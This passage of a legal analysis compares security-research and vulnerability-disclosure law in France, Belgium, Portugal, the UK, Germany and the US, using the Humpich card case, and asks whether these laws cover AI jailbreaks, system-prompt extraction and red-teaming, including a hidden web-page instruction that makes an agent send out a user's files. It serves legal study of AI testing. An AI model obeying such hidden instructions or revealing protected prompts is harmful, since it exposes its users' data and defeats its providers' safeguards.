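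Leplat thought these provisions were less new than they looked, because prosecutors could already charge most card crime as fraud or fraudulent access. In his view, the law mainly added punishment for attempts and for selling forgery tools online. He is probably right about criminals, who sooner or later use their tools to take money, but a researcher may build a tool to find out whether an attack would work and never use it to pay for anything. Before November 2001, a person who wrote a program for making false cards but made none had committed no card offence, whereas after that date simply having the program was an offence.

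The words "designed or specially adapted" narrow the offence somewhat. It should not cover an ordinary card reader or a general program for factoring numbers, since these have many other uses, but it does cover software written to produce cards that French terminals would accept. The secret key to the old cards is a harder case. It was useful to forgers, and the law covers "any data", but the key is a pair of prime numbers that follow from the banks' own public number, so it is odd to say that anyone designed or adapted them for forgery. Whoever posted the key in March 2000 probably committed no card offence by doing so, but someone who posted it in 2002 could not have been as sure of that.

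In 1998 it was not an offence for Humpich to propose a sale to the card group. Under the 2001 wording, offering a program or data made for forging cards could be an offence, even if the buyer was the organisation whose cards were at risk. Humpich could still have offered general advice, but offering a working tool would have been legally risky. A researcher who gave the tool away would have faced the same risk, because the offence covered "making available" as well as selling.

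Parliament did not include an exception for research or testing in the new offence. Brard said that his amendment on cardholders' liability, in the same law, would avoid arguments about whether a customer had acted in good or bad faith. It relied on two facts that were easier to check: whether the customer still had the real card, and whether the card used was a counterfeit. Parliament could have protected researchers in a similar way, for example by making protection depend on whether they had reported the flaw promptly and taken nothing of value.

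The bill also made companies criminally liable for card and cheque offences, according to an Assemblée nationale report, and the ministerial answer puts the maximum fine at €3.75 million. A security company whose engineers built a forgery tool without the card group's agreement therefore risked prosecution along with them. It is unknown how many researchers this deterred. No conviction for the tools offence was known by the middle of 2005, so its effect on researchers must have come mainly from its wording and the size of the penalty.

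The law gave the state a larger role in card security. It made the Banque de France responsible for overseeing the security of payment methods and let it recommend changes to card issuers. It also created the observatory that Brard had supported, to follow new technical threats. A researcher now had an obvious public body to approach, but if he brought it a working program as proof, he would be handing over the kind of tool that the same law had just made illegal to possess.

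## European laws that now protect people who report flaws

France still has the access offence for which the Paris court convicted Humpich, and the penalty has risen. The maximum for simple fraudulent access is now three years in prison and a €100,000 fine, according to *Hacker éthique et cybersécurité, est-ce possible ?* (Quemener and Kocke, 2025). Since his trial, France has added two narrow protections, one for people who hold research tools and one for people who report flaws to the state. Belgium and Portugal have gone further by making some research lawful without the system owner's consent.

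### The French exception for research tools

Article 323-3-1 of the French criminal code (*Code pénal*) forbids importing, holding, offering, transferring or making available programs, equipment or data designed or specially adapted for computer offences. It resembles the 2001 offence of holding tools for forging cards, but it applies only to people who act "without legitimate motive". A law of December 2013 named research and computer security as examples of a legitimate motive. The government said it wanted to clarify the legal position of security research, in a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The same law amended the copyright rules to let anyone entitled to use a program test its security.

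The exception protects a researcher who writes a program that could break into a server and keeps it on a laptop, but not one who runs it against somebody else's server, because the access offence has no such exception.

It also applies only to tools for the computer offences in articles 323-1 to 323-3. Card forgery is a separate offence, and the 2001 law made no exception for research. Today, Humpich could argue that he had a legitimate motive for holding software that reads a payment terminal, but not for holding software that writes false cards.

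### A confidential report to the French state

French officials who learn of an offence through their work must inform the public prosecutor, under article 40 of the Code of Criminal Procedure. Researchers who told ANSSI, the state's cybersecurity agency, about a flaw therefore risked being reported to the prosecutor for how they had found it. The Digital Republic law of October 2016 addressed this by adding article L. 2321-4 to the Defence Code.

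The article lifts the duty to inform the prosecutor when a person in good faith reports a vulnerability to ANSSI alone. The agency must keep the person's identity and the circumstances of the report confidential. It may carry out only the technical checks it needs to understand the risk, and may then warn the owner, the operator or the hosting company. The article sets no deadline and no rule on payment. Quemener and Kocke point out that ANSSI's staff decide whether a person acted in good faith, using criteria that are not precisely known.

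The article frees only ANSSI from its duty to tell the prosecutor. The access is still an offence, so an owner who finds the researcher's address in the server's records can go to the police, and a prosecutor can bring charges on that evidence. ANSSI's warning may prompt the owner to look through those records.

The French Parliament has considered stronger protection several times. In January 2016 the Assemblée nationale adopted *Amendement no 271 (Rect)* (Chapdelaine, Popelin and colleagues, 2016), which would have spared people from punishment for unauthorised access if they immediately gave warning, though a court could still have found them guilty. Another amendment published by the Assemblée would have ruled out prosecution if the warning had prevented further harm. Its sponsors called the existing case law contradictory and uncertain. The final law contained neither provision.

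Naegelen, Bricout and colleagues (2022) tried again in November with *Amendement no 452*, which proposed that a person who reported a flaw in good faith to ANSSI alone should not be prosecuted for simple access. They described this as a step beyond the 2016 law, confirming that the existing law does not bar prosecution. The Assembly rejected the amendment. The sponsors had cited a Council of Europe report that recommended punishing only break-ins for personal gain with no connection to reporting in the public interest. Humpich would have been a hard case under that test, because he hoped for personal gain and also reported a flaw that affected the public.

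The 2016 rule seems to work well within its limits. ANSSI received 243 reports under it in 2023, about half of them about websites, according to the agency's *Rapport d'activité 2023*. As of that report, ANSSI had never judged a reporter to be in bad faith or referred one to prosecutors. But these figures do not show how often owners complained.

ANSSI also notes that many people who report flaws send a copy of the report to the owner, which reveals their identity. On a strict reading they lose the legal protection too, because the article covers only people who inform ANSSI alone. The agency itself mentions only the loss of anonymity. To be safe, a researcher in France has to let the agency contact the owner.

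A larger cybersecurity bill is now going through Parliament. The Assembly passed it on 17 November 2026 by 464 votes to 64, according to LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026), and deputies and senators still have to agree on a common text. The bill would raise the number of organisations with stricter security duties from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000. It is unclear whether the final law will change the legal position of people who report flaws.

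### French judgments on access without forgery

French courts later tried people who had reached data without forging anything. Antoine Champagne, a journalist who ran the website Kitetoa, had written about customer data that the retailer Tati had left exposed online. A trial court convicted him of fraudulent access, but the Paris Court of Appeal acquitted him on 30 October 2002. According to teaching notes from Université Paris-Saclay, the court reasoned that he had reached the data with an ordinary browser on a site full of security flaws, so nobody could prove that he knew he was doing something illegal.

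Olivier Laurelli, a blogger known as Bluetouff, found internal documents of the French food safety agency through a Google search and downloaded thousands of them. In 2014 the Paris Court of Appeal acquitted him of fraudulent access because he had got in through the agency's own mistake. But it convicted him of remaining in the system and copying the data, because he had come across a login page while browsing and must have realised that the area was private. The court fined him €3,000, and France's highest criminal court upheld the conviction in 2015.

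The two judgments can be reconciled because in both cases the owner had left the data open, and the result depended on what the visitor knew. Neither ruling would have helped Humpich much, because he had decrypted what he found in the terminal and could hardly argue that he had no sign it was protected.

### Belgium's 2023 regime

Ethical hacking was a crime in Belgium until 2023, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Parliament then amended a 2019 law on network security to permit it under certain conditions. PortSwigger's *Belgium launches nationwide safe harbor for ethical hackers* reports the national cybersecurity agency's view that no other European country had adopted such a comprehensive scheme. A law that took effect on 18 October 2024 now governs the scheme.

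Anyone may use the procedure, including a company or an employee of the organisation whose system has the flaw. The tester needs the owner's permission only if the system belongs to one of a few sensitive bodies, such as the police, the intelligence services, the courts and the main nuclear sites. These bodies must agree in writing before the research begins.

The agency, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, sets out the conditions in guidance last updated in August 2025:

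- **Intent:** The tester must have no fraudulent purpose and no wish to cause harm.
- **Necessity:** The tester may do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw and report it. If a small test is enough, the tester must stop there.
- **Deadline:** The owner and the agency must both receive a short notice within 24 hours of the discovery and a full report within 72 hours.
- **Publication:** The tester may not publish details of the flaw without the agency's consent. If the agency has not decided within 90 days of a formal request, the tester may assume that it does not object.
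- **Payment:** The tester may not try to sell the information to the owner or anyone else, unless they explicitly agreed on a reward beforehand.

The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium treats an attempt to sell information about a flaw as an example of fraudulent or malicious use. In Belgium, someone who finds a flaw and asks for payment therefore risks losing legal protection even without making a threat, though bug bounties remain lawful.

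The 24-hour deadline starts only once the tester has had a reasonable period to investigate and should reasonably have recognised a potential vulnerability. The full report must include precise steps to reproduce the flaw, so complying with the law involves some demonstration of it.

A tester who meets the conditions has a legal justification for certain offences, including unauthorised access, copying or changing data, possessing hacking tools, intercepting communications and breaching professional secrecy. Forgery, fraud and theft are not on the list. The Centre describes the protection as covering both criminal and civil law. The guidance lists phishing, password theft, malicious software and attacks that overload a service among the methods that a tester will usually have no good reason to use.

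The Centre reviews whether a tester met the conditions, if necessary with the public prosecutor's office, but only the courts can settle the matter. A tester who has misjudged what was proportionate may not find out until a case has begun. A Belgian defendant is still in a much better position than a French one, because the Belgian has a legal argument that can lead to an acquittal.

### Portugal's 2025 change

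Portugal added article 8-A to its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025. The government published the decree on 4 December 2025, and it took effect on 3 April 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) reports that the article's title refers to acts that are not offences because of the public interest in cybersecurity. The article covers unauthorised access and the interception of data.

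The conditions on intent and payment are stricter than Belgium's. Testers must aim only to find flaws they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They must not seek any economic advantage beyond normal professional pay, so a salaried security researcher can qualify but a freelancer who hopes to sell a discovery cannot.

The tester may do only what is needed to identify the flaw and must not interrupt a service or damage or delete data. The article also prohibits phishing, password theft and malicious software. The tester must immediately report the flaw to the system's owner, the national cybersecurity centre (CNCS) and whoever is responsible for any personal data involved. The article doesn't set a fixed number of hours for the report. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* also stresses immediate disclosure to the CNCS. The tester must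 keep any data obtained confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair.

| | France, article L. 2321-4 | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Good faith | No fraudulent purpose or wish to harm | Only to find flaws and improve security |
| Necessity | No rule | Only what is necessary and proportionate | Only what is needed to identify the flaw |
| Who receives the report | ANSSI alone | The owner and the national agency | The owner, the national agency and anyone responsible for personal data involved |
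| Deadline | None | 24 hours, then 72 hours for the full report | Immediately |
| Publication | No rule | Only with the agency's consent | No requirement for the agency's consent, but data obtained stays confidential |
| Payment | No rule | Only if agreed beforehand | Nothing beyond normal professional pay |
| Effect | ANSSI need not tell the prosecutor | The listed offences are justified | Access and interception are not punishable |

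The French and Belgian rules conflict on who should receive the report. A researcher who finds the same flaw in systems in Paris and Brussels must tell the Belgian owner directly, but can rely fully on the French article only by letting ANSSI contact the French owner.

### Reform proposals in the United Kingdom and Germany

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence and has no defence for research in the public interest. The CyberUp Campaign, a group backed by security companies, has asked for one since 2020. It wants courts to consider the balance of harm and benefit, whether the act was proportionate, and the person's intent and competence. The Belgian and Portuguese conditions do not include competence. Considering it might reassure system owners, but could work against self-taught researchers such as Humpich.

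The government did not accept amendments that members of the House of Lords proposed during debates on a data bill in 2024 and 2025. But in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards.

In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry published a draft law under which access would not count as unauthorised if the researcher intended to find a security gap, intended to report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office, and did only what was necessary to find it. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft never became law. The parties that formed the next government promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty.

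In January 2024 a court in Jülich, Germany, fined a programmer €3,000. He had found a readable password in a company's software and used it to reach a database of many people's customer data. The court treated the password as protection he had overcome, even though he had forged nothing.

Neither country had changed its law by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether either government had followed its promise with a bill by late 2026, so a researcher cannot count on a defence in either place.

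### Humpich's conduct under the present rules

The table shows how the French, Belgian and Portuguese rules would apply if Humpich did the same thing today in each country. For France, it uses article L. 2321-4 because the exception for tools could help him only with software for studying the terminal.

| What Humpich did | France | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a terminal and decrypted its data | Still an offence | Could qualify | Could qualify |
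| Waited months before telling anyone | No deadline | Fails | Fails |
| Told only the card group | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Asked to be paid | Might count against good faith | Fails | Fails |
| Programmed false cards | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bought metro tickets with them | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Kept the details private | No rule | Passes | Passes |

The newer laws treat Humpich's years of work on the terminal more favourably than the rest of his conduct. Belgium's procedure covers both an information system and the products that belong to it, so the Paris court's view that an isolated terminal was part of the card network would help him by bringing the terminal within the scheme. However, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025) reports that Belgian law now protects only attacks that involve remote access, not physical ones, and gives breaking and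 entering as its example. Humpich opened a machine he had bought, which a Belgian court could reasonably accept, but the point is open to argument.

His delay would be harder to excuse. Belgium would allow him time to check his result, but probably not the months he took to approach the card group after factoring the number. Reporting only to the card group would also disqualify him in both countries, even if he had done so on the day of his discovery.

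Belgian and Portuguese law would not protect Humpich's request for payment, because both exclude uninvited sales. This would be true whether he asked for 2 million francs or 200 million, and even if the deal was called consulting, as he described it. Portugal allows normal professional pay, but nobody had employed Humpich to test bank cards. Belgium would have allowed payment if the card group had offered a reward before he began, but in the 1990s it had not.

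Asking for money is still not an element of the access offence, but under the newer laws anyone who asks loses the protection that would otherwise excuse the access. A request for payment therefore matters more in these countries today than it did at Humpich's trial, at least in deciding guilt.

The false cards fall outside these protections for a different reason. Belgium's justification applies only to listed offences, and the list does not include computer forgery or computer fraud, which are separate offences in Belgian law. Portugal's article covers access and interception, but other articles of the same cybercrime law punish making or using counterfeit payment cards. Humpich could have met every condition on intent, timing and payment and still have faced these charges.

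Humpich's metro tickets also raise a problem of necessity, because even one purchase was hard to justify if he could have shown the same thing on his own terminal.

These laws would protect a more cautious Humpich much better. Suppose he opens his terminal and factors the number, but makes no cards. The next morning he sends the card group and the national agency a short notice, and two days later he sends them a full report. He asks for nothing in return. In Belgium or Portugal he would have a good defence to the access charge. In France he could send the same information to ANSSI alone, and the agency would not report him. But if the card group discovered who he was and complained, a French court could still convict him for opening the terminal.

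Even in the cautious version, Humpich would have had trouble proving the flaw. The card group reportedly did not believe him until it saw working cards. Belgian law lets a tester introduce data into a system to prove a flaw, but it does not excuse forgery. So he could have described the weakness in detail and perhaps simulated it, but probably not made the card that would convince the banks. The agency can examine the system itself, which partly solves this problem, though it has no duty to check every report.

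### Whether these laws cover jailbreaks

The laws that protect people who report flaws were all written for computer security. The French article refers to a vulnerability affecting the security of a data-processing system. Belgium defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a digital product or service "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". Portugal's exemption concerns vulnerabilities in information systems and in digital products and services.

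An AI model can have a flaw of this kind. The leak of customer records in the hypothetical pharmacy case clearly affects security. The same is true if a hidden instruction in a web page makes an AI agent send out its user's private files. It shouldn't matter that the attacker used ordinary language instead of computer code.

A jailbreak that only gets a model to write something forbidden is harder to classify. European Union law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include actions that could harm a system's users or other people, so a researcher could argue that a model which gives dangerous instructions has a weakness that others can exploit to cause such harm. But the Belgian guidance requires the tester's actions to be aimed at improving the system's security, and a model that gives a forbidden answer may be working normally as a computer system, with all its data safe. This narrower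 reading is probably the more natural one, and a tester would be unwise to rely on the broader one. A test for biased medical advice fits the wording even less, because a model can give biased advice without any attacker being involved.

The French cybersecurity bill originally counted weaknesses in a system's users as vulnerabilities. *Amendement no CS297* (Le Hénanff, 2025) removed those words because the European definition does not include the human factor. Tricking a bank employee is therefore outside the definition. Jailbreaking also often works by persuasion, but the weakness is in the model, which is part of the product. The amendment does not exclude jailbreaks, though it also does not make every violation of a usage rule a security flaw.

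The French exception for research tools matters only if a jailbreak is data designed or specially adapted for one of the computer offences. One of these offences is distorting how a system works, which a prosecutor might try to apply to a jailbreak. If a court accepted that, a researcher could plead a legitimate motive for keeping a collection of jailbreaks, but not for typing them into someone else's model, because the exception covers holding the tool and not using it.

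A law that excuses unauthorised access may add little protection for a tester with an ordinary account, who may not have committed that offence. The Kitetoa judgment supports the tester, who reaches the model in the normal way, but the Bluetouff judgment suggests that a court might ask what the tester knew after the model refused. A refusal differs from a login page because the user is allowed to be in the conversation and the model withholds only an answer.

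Location can also limit the protection. The Belgian scheme applies to products and systems located in Belgium, wherever their owner is based. A researcher in Brussels who tests a model on servers in another country may therefore have to rely on that country's law, which the Centre warns may not protect them.

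## American prosecution policy and the refused copyright exemption for AI research

Testing a well-known chatbot from Brussels often involves the United States too, where the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has no defence for good-faith research. Researchers there rely on a Supreme Court decision that narrowed the statute and on a policy on when federal prosecutors should not use it. In the 2024 review of copyright exemptions, AI researchers asked for an exception to the rule against bypassing technical protections. The Copyright Office refused, for reasons that partly helped them.

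### What Van Buren settled

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. It covers at least every computer connected to the internet. Penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison.

Courts disagreed for years about whether people exceed their access when they log in properly but break the rules of the account. The Supreme Court largely settled the point in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

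The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that the test is whether the gates are up or down, meaning whether a person can enter the computer and the particular area of it, such as a folder or database. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his corrupt reason for searching it did not make the search a CFAA offence. Barrett noted that Congress had removed a reference to the user's purpose from the statute.

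The majority also noted that the government's reading would make it a crime to break any computer-use policy. An employee who read the news on a work computer would be a criminal, and so might someone who used a pseudonym on Facebook. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared Van Buren to a valet who is allowed to park a customer's car but takes it for a joyride.

The opinion also bears on whether a forbidden answer from an AI model can count as damage. The majority read "damage" and "loss", the terms that govern what a plaintiff can recover, as technological harms such as corrupted files. A model normally works as before after giving a forbidden answer, with its files intact. A tester who sent so many automated prompts that the service slowed down would be in a weaker position.

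In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. The digital-rights group EFF thinks the rest of the opinion makes it hard for a company to turn a rule about use into a limit on access by clever drafting. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, an essay on the American Constitution Society's website, takes the opposite view, which it admits is unusual, and argues that if the CFAA gives legal force to passwords, it should give the same force to cease-and-desist letters. The question matters to AI testers because a provider can send a letter or rewrite its terms far more easily than it can build a model that refuses every forbidden request.

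### Whether a prompt can be unauthorised access

Van Buren did not involve AI, but its test can apply to a chatbot. A tester who types a jailbreak from an account in good standing is already authorized to use the system. The model generates its answer in response to her prompt, so it is hard to name a file or folder that she was not allowed to open. Under the majority's reasoning, she has probably used the service in a way the provider dislikes without entering an area closed to her.

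The tester's position is weaker if the prompt brings out something stored in the system. Many chatbots run on hidden instructions, called a system prompt, which their developers try to keep them from revealing. These instructions are more like a closed file because they are an existing text that the provider withholds. Other customers' records are the clearest case. If Nadia, the engineer in the pharmacy example, had asked the chatbot for a stranger's allergy notes instead of her own dummy ones, a prosecutor could have compared it to opening the stranger's account.

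Prosecutors could also use a model's refusal as evidence. To convict, they must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. According to the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, section 9-48.000 of the manual for federal prosecutors, that proof can include technology meant to keep people out, even if it failed. Someone who rewords a request twenty times after a refusal plainly knows the provider does not want the model to answer. But prosecutors would still have to identify a part of the computer that was closed to that person, and a model's refusal does not close off any part of the computer.

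### The 2022 charging policy

The same section of the manual contains the department's policy on charging CFAA cases. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration, rather than a contract, divides the computer into areas. The defendant must also have had no right under any circumstances to enter the area they accessed. The policy may be narrower than the statute, because the Supreme Court left open whether contracts can also limit access.

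Under the policy, prosecutors may not bring a CFAA charge solely because someone broke the terms of a web service open to the public. This rule covers services that let people register, free or for a fee, without a human checking them, which describes most chatbots. The policy also treats using a pseudonym against a site's rules as only a breach of contract, so the invented name on Nadia's second pharmacy account should not lead to a CFAA charge.

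Her position would change if the pharmacy or the model provider told her to stop. When an owner expressly withdraws permission, for example in a clear letter that the user receives and understands, the department treats any later access as unauthorised. A clear enough email banning a tester could have the same effect. If she then opened a new account and ran the same tests, she would face a much greater risk of prosecution.

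Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended and carried out good-faith security research. The department took its definition of such research from the Copyright Office's 2021 review of exemptions. The definition is based on the researcher's purpose and on avoiding harm.

The definition covers only some AI testing. It refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability", and the department's stated goal in CFAA cases is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A biased answer threatens none of these. But a tester who uses an ordinary account to look for bias probably has not committed unauthorised access, so she may not need a policy that excuses it.

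Before charging anyone under the CFAA, a prosecutor must consult the department's specialists in computer crime. A charge of exceeding authorised access against their advice needs approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office. These rules make it less likely that one overzealous prosecutor will charge a researcher, but a defendant cannot ask a court to enforce them. State prosecutors are also free to ignore the policy and can charge a researcher whose test breaks a state computer-crime law. Several states had such laws before Congress passed the first federal one in 1984.

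The policy was still in the manual in May 2026, and its text had not changed since May 2022. The Department of Justice has archived the original press release with a warning that its contents may be outdated, but that does not withdraw the policy. The department can revise the policy at any time, so a researcher should check the manual shortly before a test.

### An offer to sell and a threat

The policy excludes research done for extortion but does not mention offers to sell a finding. Extortion is getting money by threatening to do something if the owner refuses, and the CFAA separately makes it a crime to demand money while threatening to damage a computer or expose information taken from it without permission. "Pay me by Friday or I publish" is a threat, but an offer to sell the owner a report on a flaw is not, even if the owner finds it alarming.

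Many messages fall between the two. A finder might mention that a journalist has been asking about the flaw, or that criminals will surely find it soon. Either remark could be a fair warning or a polite threat. A prosecutor would probably look at whether the finder set a deadline, hid their identity or asked for a sum that bore no relation to the work.

Humpich approached the card group openly, and neither of the main press accounts reports a threat. Asking for money, even the highest reported price of 200 million francs, is not itself a threat, so an American extortion charge would probably have failed on these facts.

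That would not have made him a good-faith researcher under the policy. His years of study can count as testing, but the policy also requires the researcher to use the results primarily to promote security. A researcher who withholds the details until the owner pays is using them, at least for the moment, to make money. So a researcher who makes an uninvited offer can lose the benefit of the policy even if the offer is not a crime. It is safer to give the owner everything needed for the repair and only then offer paid help, because the owner can refuse the offer without leaving the system exposed.

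American prosecutors would also have had more trouble than the French in prosecuting Humpich for studying the terminal. Under the policy, they ask whether anyone with the power to permit the access had done so, and Humpich owned the terminal. They could still have charged him with fraud over his forged cards.

### What the petitioners asked for

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical protections, could also apply to someone who opens a payment terminal and decrypts its software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, the head of the Copyright Office. One exemption already covers good-faith security research, but only on a lawfully acquired device or with permission from the system's owner or operator. A second-hand terminal might therefore qualify, but a chatbot running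 on its provider's servers usually would not unless the provider agreed.

In the review that ended in October 2024, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), three supporters, HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, then wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. They worried that the security exemption might not protect someone who tests whether a model will discriminate by race. A group of academics backed them and suggested the name "trustworthiness research".

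The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of this kind of research. NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department telecommunications agency that the Register must consult, went further and supported an exemption.

The opponents were ACT, a trade association for app developers; DVD CCA and AACS LA, two organisations concerned with copy protection on video discs; and a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators II. They thought the request was far too broad. A lawyer for the coalition said the proposed wording could reach "any computer under the sun", and the disc organisations pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into Blu-ray players. The opponents also argued that AI policy was a matter for legislators. Their best objection was that the researchers had not shown which technical lock they needed to break. In the opponents'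 view, the researchers' obstacle was the providers' terms of use, which no copyright exemption could change.

### Why the Copyright Office refused

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with that objection. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But the people asking for an exemption have to prove that section 1201 is what stands in their way, and she concluded that they had not. She limited her analysis to generative AI that providers run as an online service, since the supporters had given no examples of blocked research on other systems. The researchers had named three kinds of restriction:

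| Restriction | What researchers do | Why the Register thought section 1201 was not the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Open a new account after a ban, or use a valid one against the terms | Most district courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention |
| Limits on how many requests a user may send | Wait between requests or otherwise avoid the limit | The limits do not control access to a work, and waiting is closer to compliance |
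| Safeguards against harmful output | Word a prompt so that the model answers anyway | Countless prompts pass the safeguards in ordinary use, and nothing showed that the system processes a jailbreak differently |

The reasoning about accounts rests on court decisions and is fairly secure. The argument that countless prompts get through is weaker, because a filter can block one answer while letting thousands of others pass. The disc organisations argued more convincingly that bypassing a safeguard on a model's output gives the user no more access to the copyrighted software behind it. Perlmutter agreed that the evidence about which copyrighted works the researchers accessed was limited, but she did not settle the question.

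NTIA agreed with her about accounts and request limits but not about all jailbreaks. It thought that a researcher who used a jailbreak to extract a system prompt would be circumventing a protection, since the developer had trained the model to withhold that text. Such prompts also come closest to entering a closed area under the CFAA. Testers who want to stay clear of both laws therefore have more reason to be careful about extracting system prompts than about getting a model to give answers it was trained to refuse.

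The researchers' examples did not persuade Perlmutter that fear of section 1201 had stopped anyone. One team testing jailbreaks on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, had to limit its experiments because repeated attempts led to account suspensions, but it did not say that copyright law had influenced its decision. The artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended had opened two more accounts and finished his project, and there was no evidence that the company had threatened him under section 1201. The record also included several jailbreak studies of ChatGPT and other chatbots that had gone ahead without apparent trouble.

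Perlmutter thought an exemption might even do harm by implying that similar research outside its terms was illegal. She would also have had "significant reservations" about letting people circumvent protections on servers they had no legal right to use. High-volume testing of an AI model costs the provider money, and she wanted to consider whether that could affect free or cheap services for the public. Humpich's work differed because he used his own terminal, at no cost to the card group.

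As a fallback, NTIA asked the Register to read the existing security exemption as covering at least some AI research, arguing that a biased output could itself be a security flaw. She declined, partly because nobody had requested that change through the proper procedure. The change would probably not have helped most testers, because the exemption covers only lawfully acquired devices and authorised access.

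The Copyright Office said it was not judging the research itself. Suzy Wilson, an official there, said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), "It simply is not within the scope of 1201." Perlmutter suggested that Congress might wish to act.

Supporters of the petition saw some benefit in the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning "actually good news" because the Office had found that common methods of AI testing do not in themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* was more reserved, saying that the decision had reduced the legal risk but fallen short of the protection the company wanted.

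Both reactions are reasonable. A researcher sued by a provider under section 1201 could cite Register Perlmutter's analysis, and a court might well find it persuasive. But she was deciding whether to recommend an exemption, on a limited record, and a judge could disagree with her. Her reasoning also does not apply to the CFAA. Opening a new account after a ban is probably not circumvention under copyright law, but federal prosecutors can treat it as unauthorised access if the ban was clear.

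### Whether legal threats deter researchers

Perlmutter's complaint about missing examples leaves open how often legal risk stops research. In 2016, a working group that NTIA convened reported the best-known American survey of security researchers, with responses from 414 researchers and 285 software vendors. Sixty per cent of the researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw.

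That is a large share, but the question was about what people might do. In practice, 92% of the researchers generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. Those who had done something else, such as publishing at once, had usually acted out of frustration with the vendor, mostly over poor communication. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* quotes the report's conclusion that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se" but could change how researchers chose to disclose. The survey was of people already doing the work, so it could also have missed those whom legal fear had kept out of the field.

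Only 15% of the researchers expected a bounty, while 70% expected the vendor to communicate regularly about the flaw. Humpich hoped to be paid, which would have put him in the minority.

A newer pilot survey asked security researchers and journalists about threats they had actually received. *Under Pressure* (2026), an article about the survey on DataBreaches.net, reports that 69% of respondents said they or their employer had faced a threat of legal action, such as a lawsuit or arrest. A summary of the same survey puts the share who had received a legal threat at half. The 69% figure may be higher because it includes threats to employers. The survey was small, with only about 20 journalists (each made up about 5% of the group), and people who have received threats may have been more willing to answer it.

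These figures show that legal threats are common among the people who responded. They are weaker evidence of how much research the threats prevented, because a person can receive a threat and publish anyway. In a few documented cases, researchers did stop or change their work. In a well-known early case, Princeton researchers received a threat under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and withdrew a paper that a conference had already accepted.

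The evidence about AI researchers is more informal. Longpre and colleagues drew on conversations among themselves and with others who test AI models. Some researchers waited to see what happened to the first people who tried a kind of test, or chose milder attacks because they were unsure how a company would respond. Others shared findings only with close contacts. These reports are plausible, but they come from people who were arguing for more protection, and they mix fear of legal action with fear of losing an account. Perlmutter had the same difficulty with the evidence, because an exemption from section 1201 could have addressed only the fear of legal action under copyright law.

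### The next review

The Copyright Office has begun the review that will decide the exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office published its proposed rule on 28 October and grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. It is unclear whether AI research is one of them.

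The existing exemption for security research seems likely to be renewed. Blaze and Bellovin, two computer security academics, petitioned for its renewal, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which faces opposition and needs a full review. Renewal would keep the present limits, so the exemption would still do little for people who test a provider's online model without permission.

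Supporters of new exemptions must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. If AI researchers try again, they will need evidence that was missing in 2024, such as a project that someone abandoned because of section 1201 rather than because a provider closed their account. They might have a better chance with AI software that runs on a device they own, where the provider cannot shut them out as easily and a technical lock may be what stops them.

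## The 2024 proposal for an AI safe harbour and its later uptake

In March 2024, seven months before the Copyright Office refused a copyright exemption, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two promises to people who test released models in good faith. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from lawsuits. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, which a copyright exemption could not have reopened if a company closed them. The co-authors included Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had repeatedly suspended. They built on a 2022 proposal to protect journalists and researchers who study social media platforms.

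That month, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to the US Congress by three of the co-authors (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024).

### How the legal safe harbour would work

The company first publishes rules for testing in its vulnerability disclosure policy. It then promises not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who follows them. The model wording deals with each likely claim separately:

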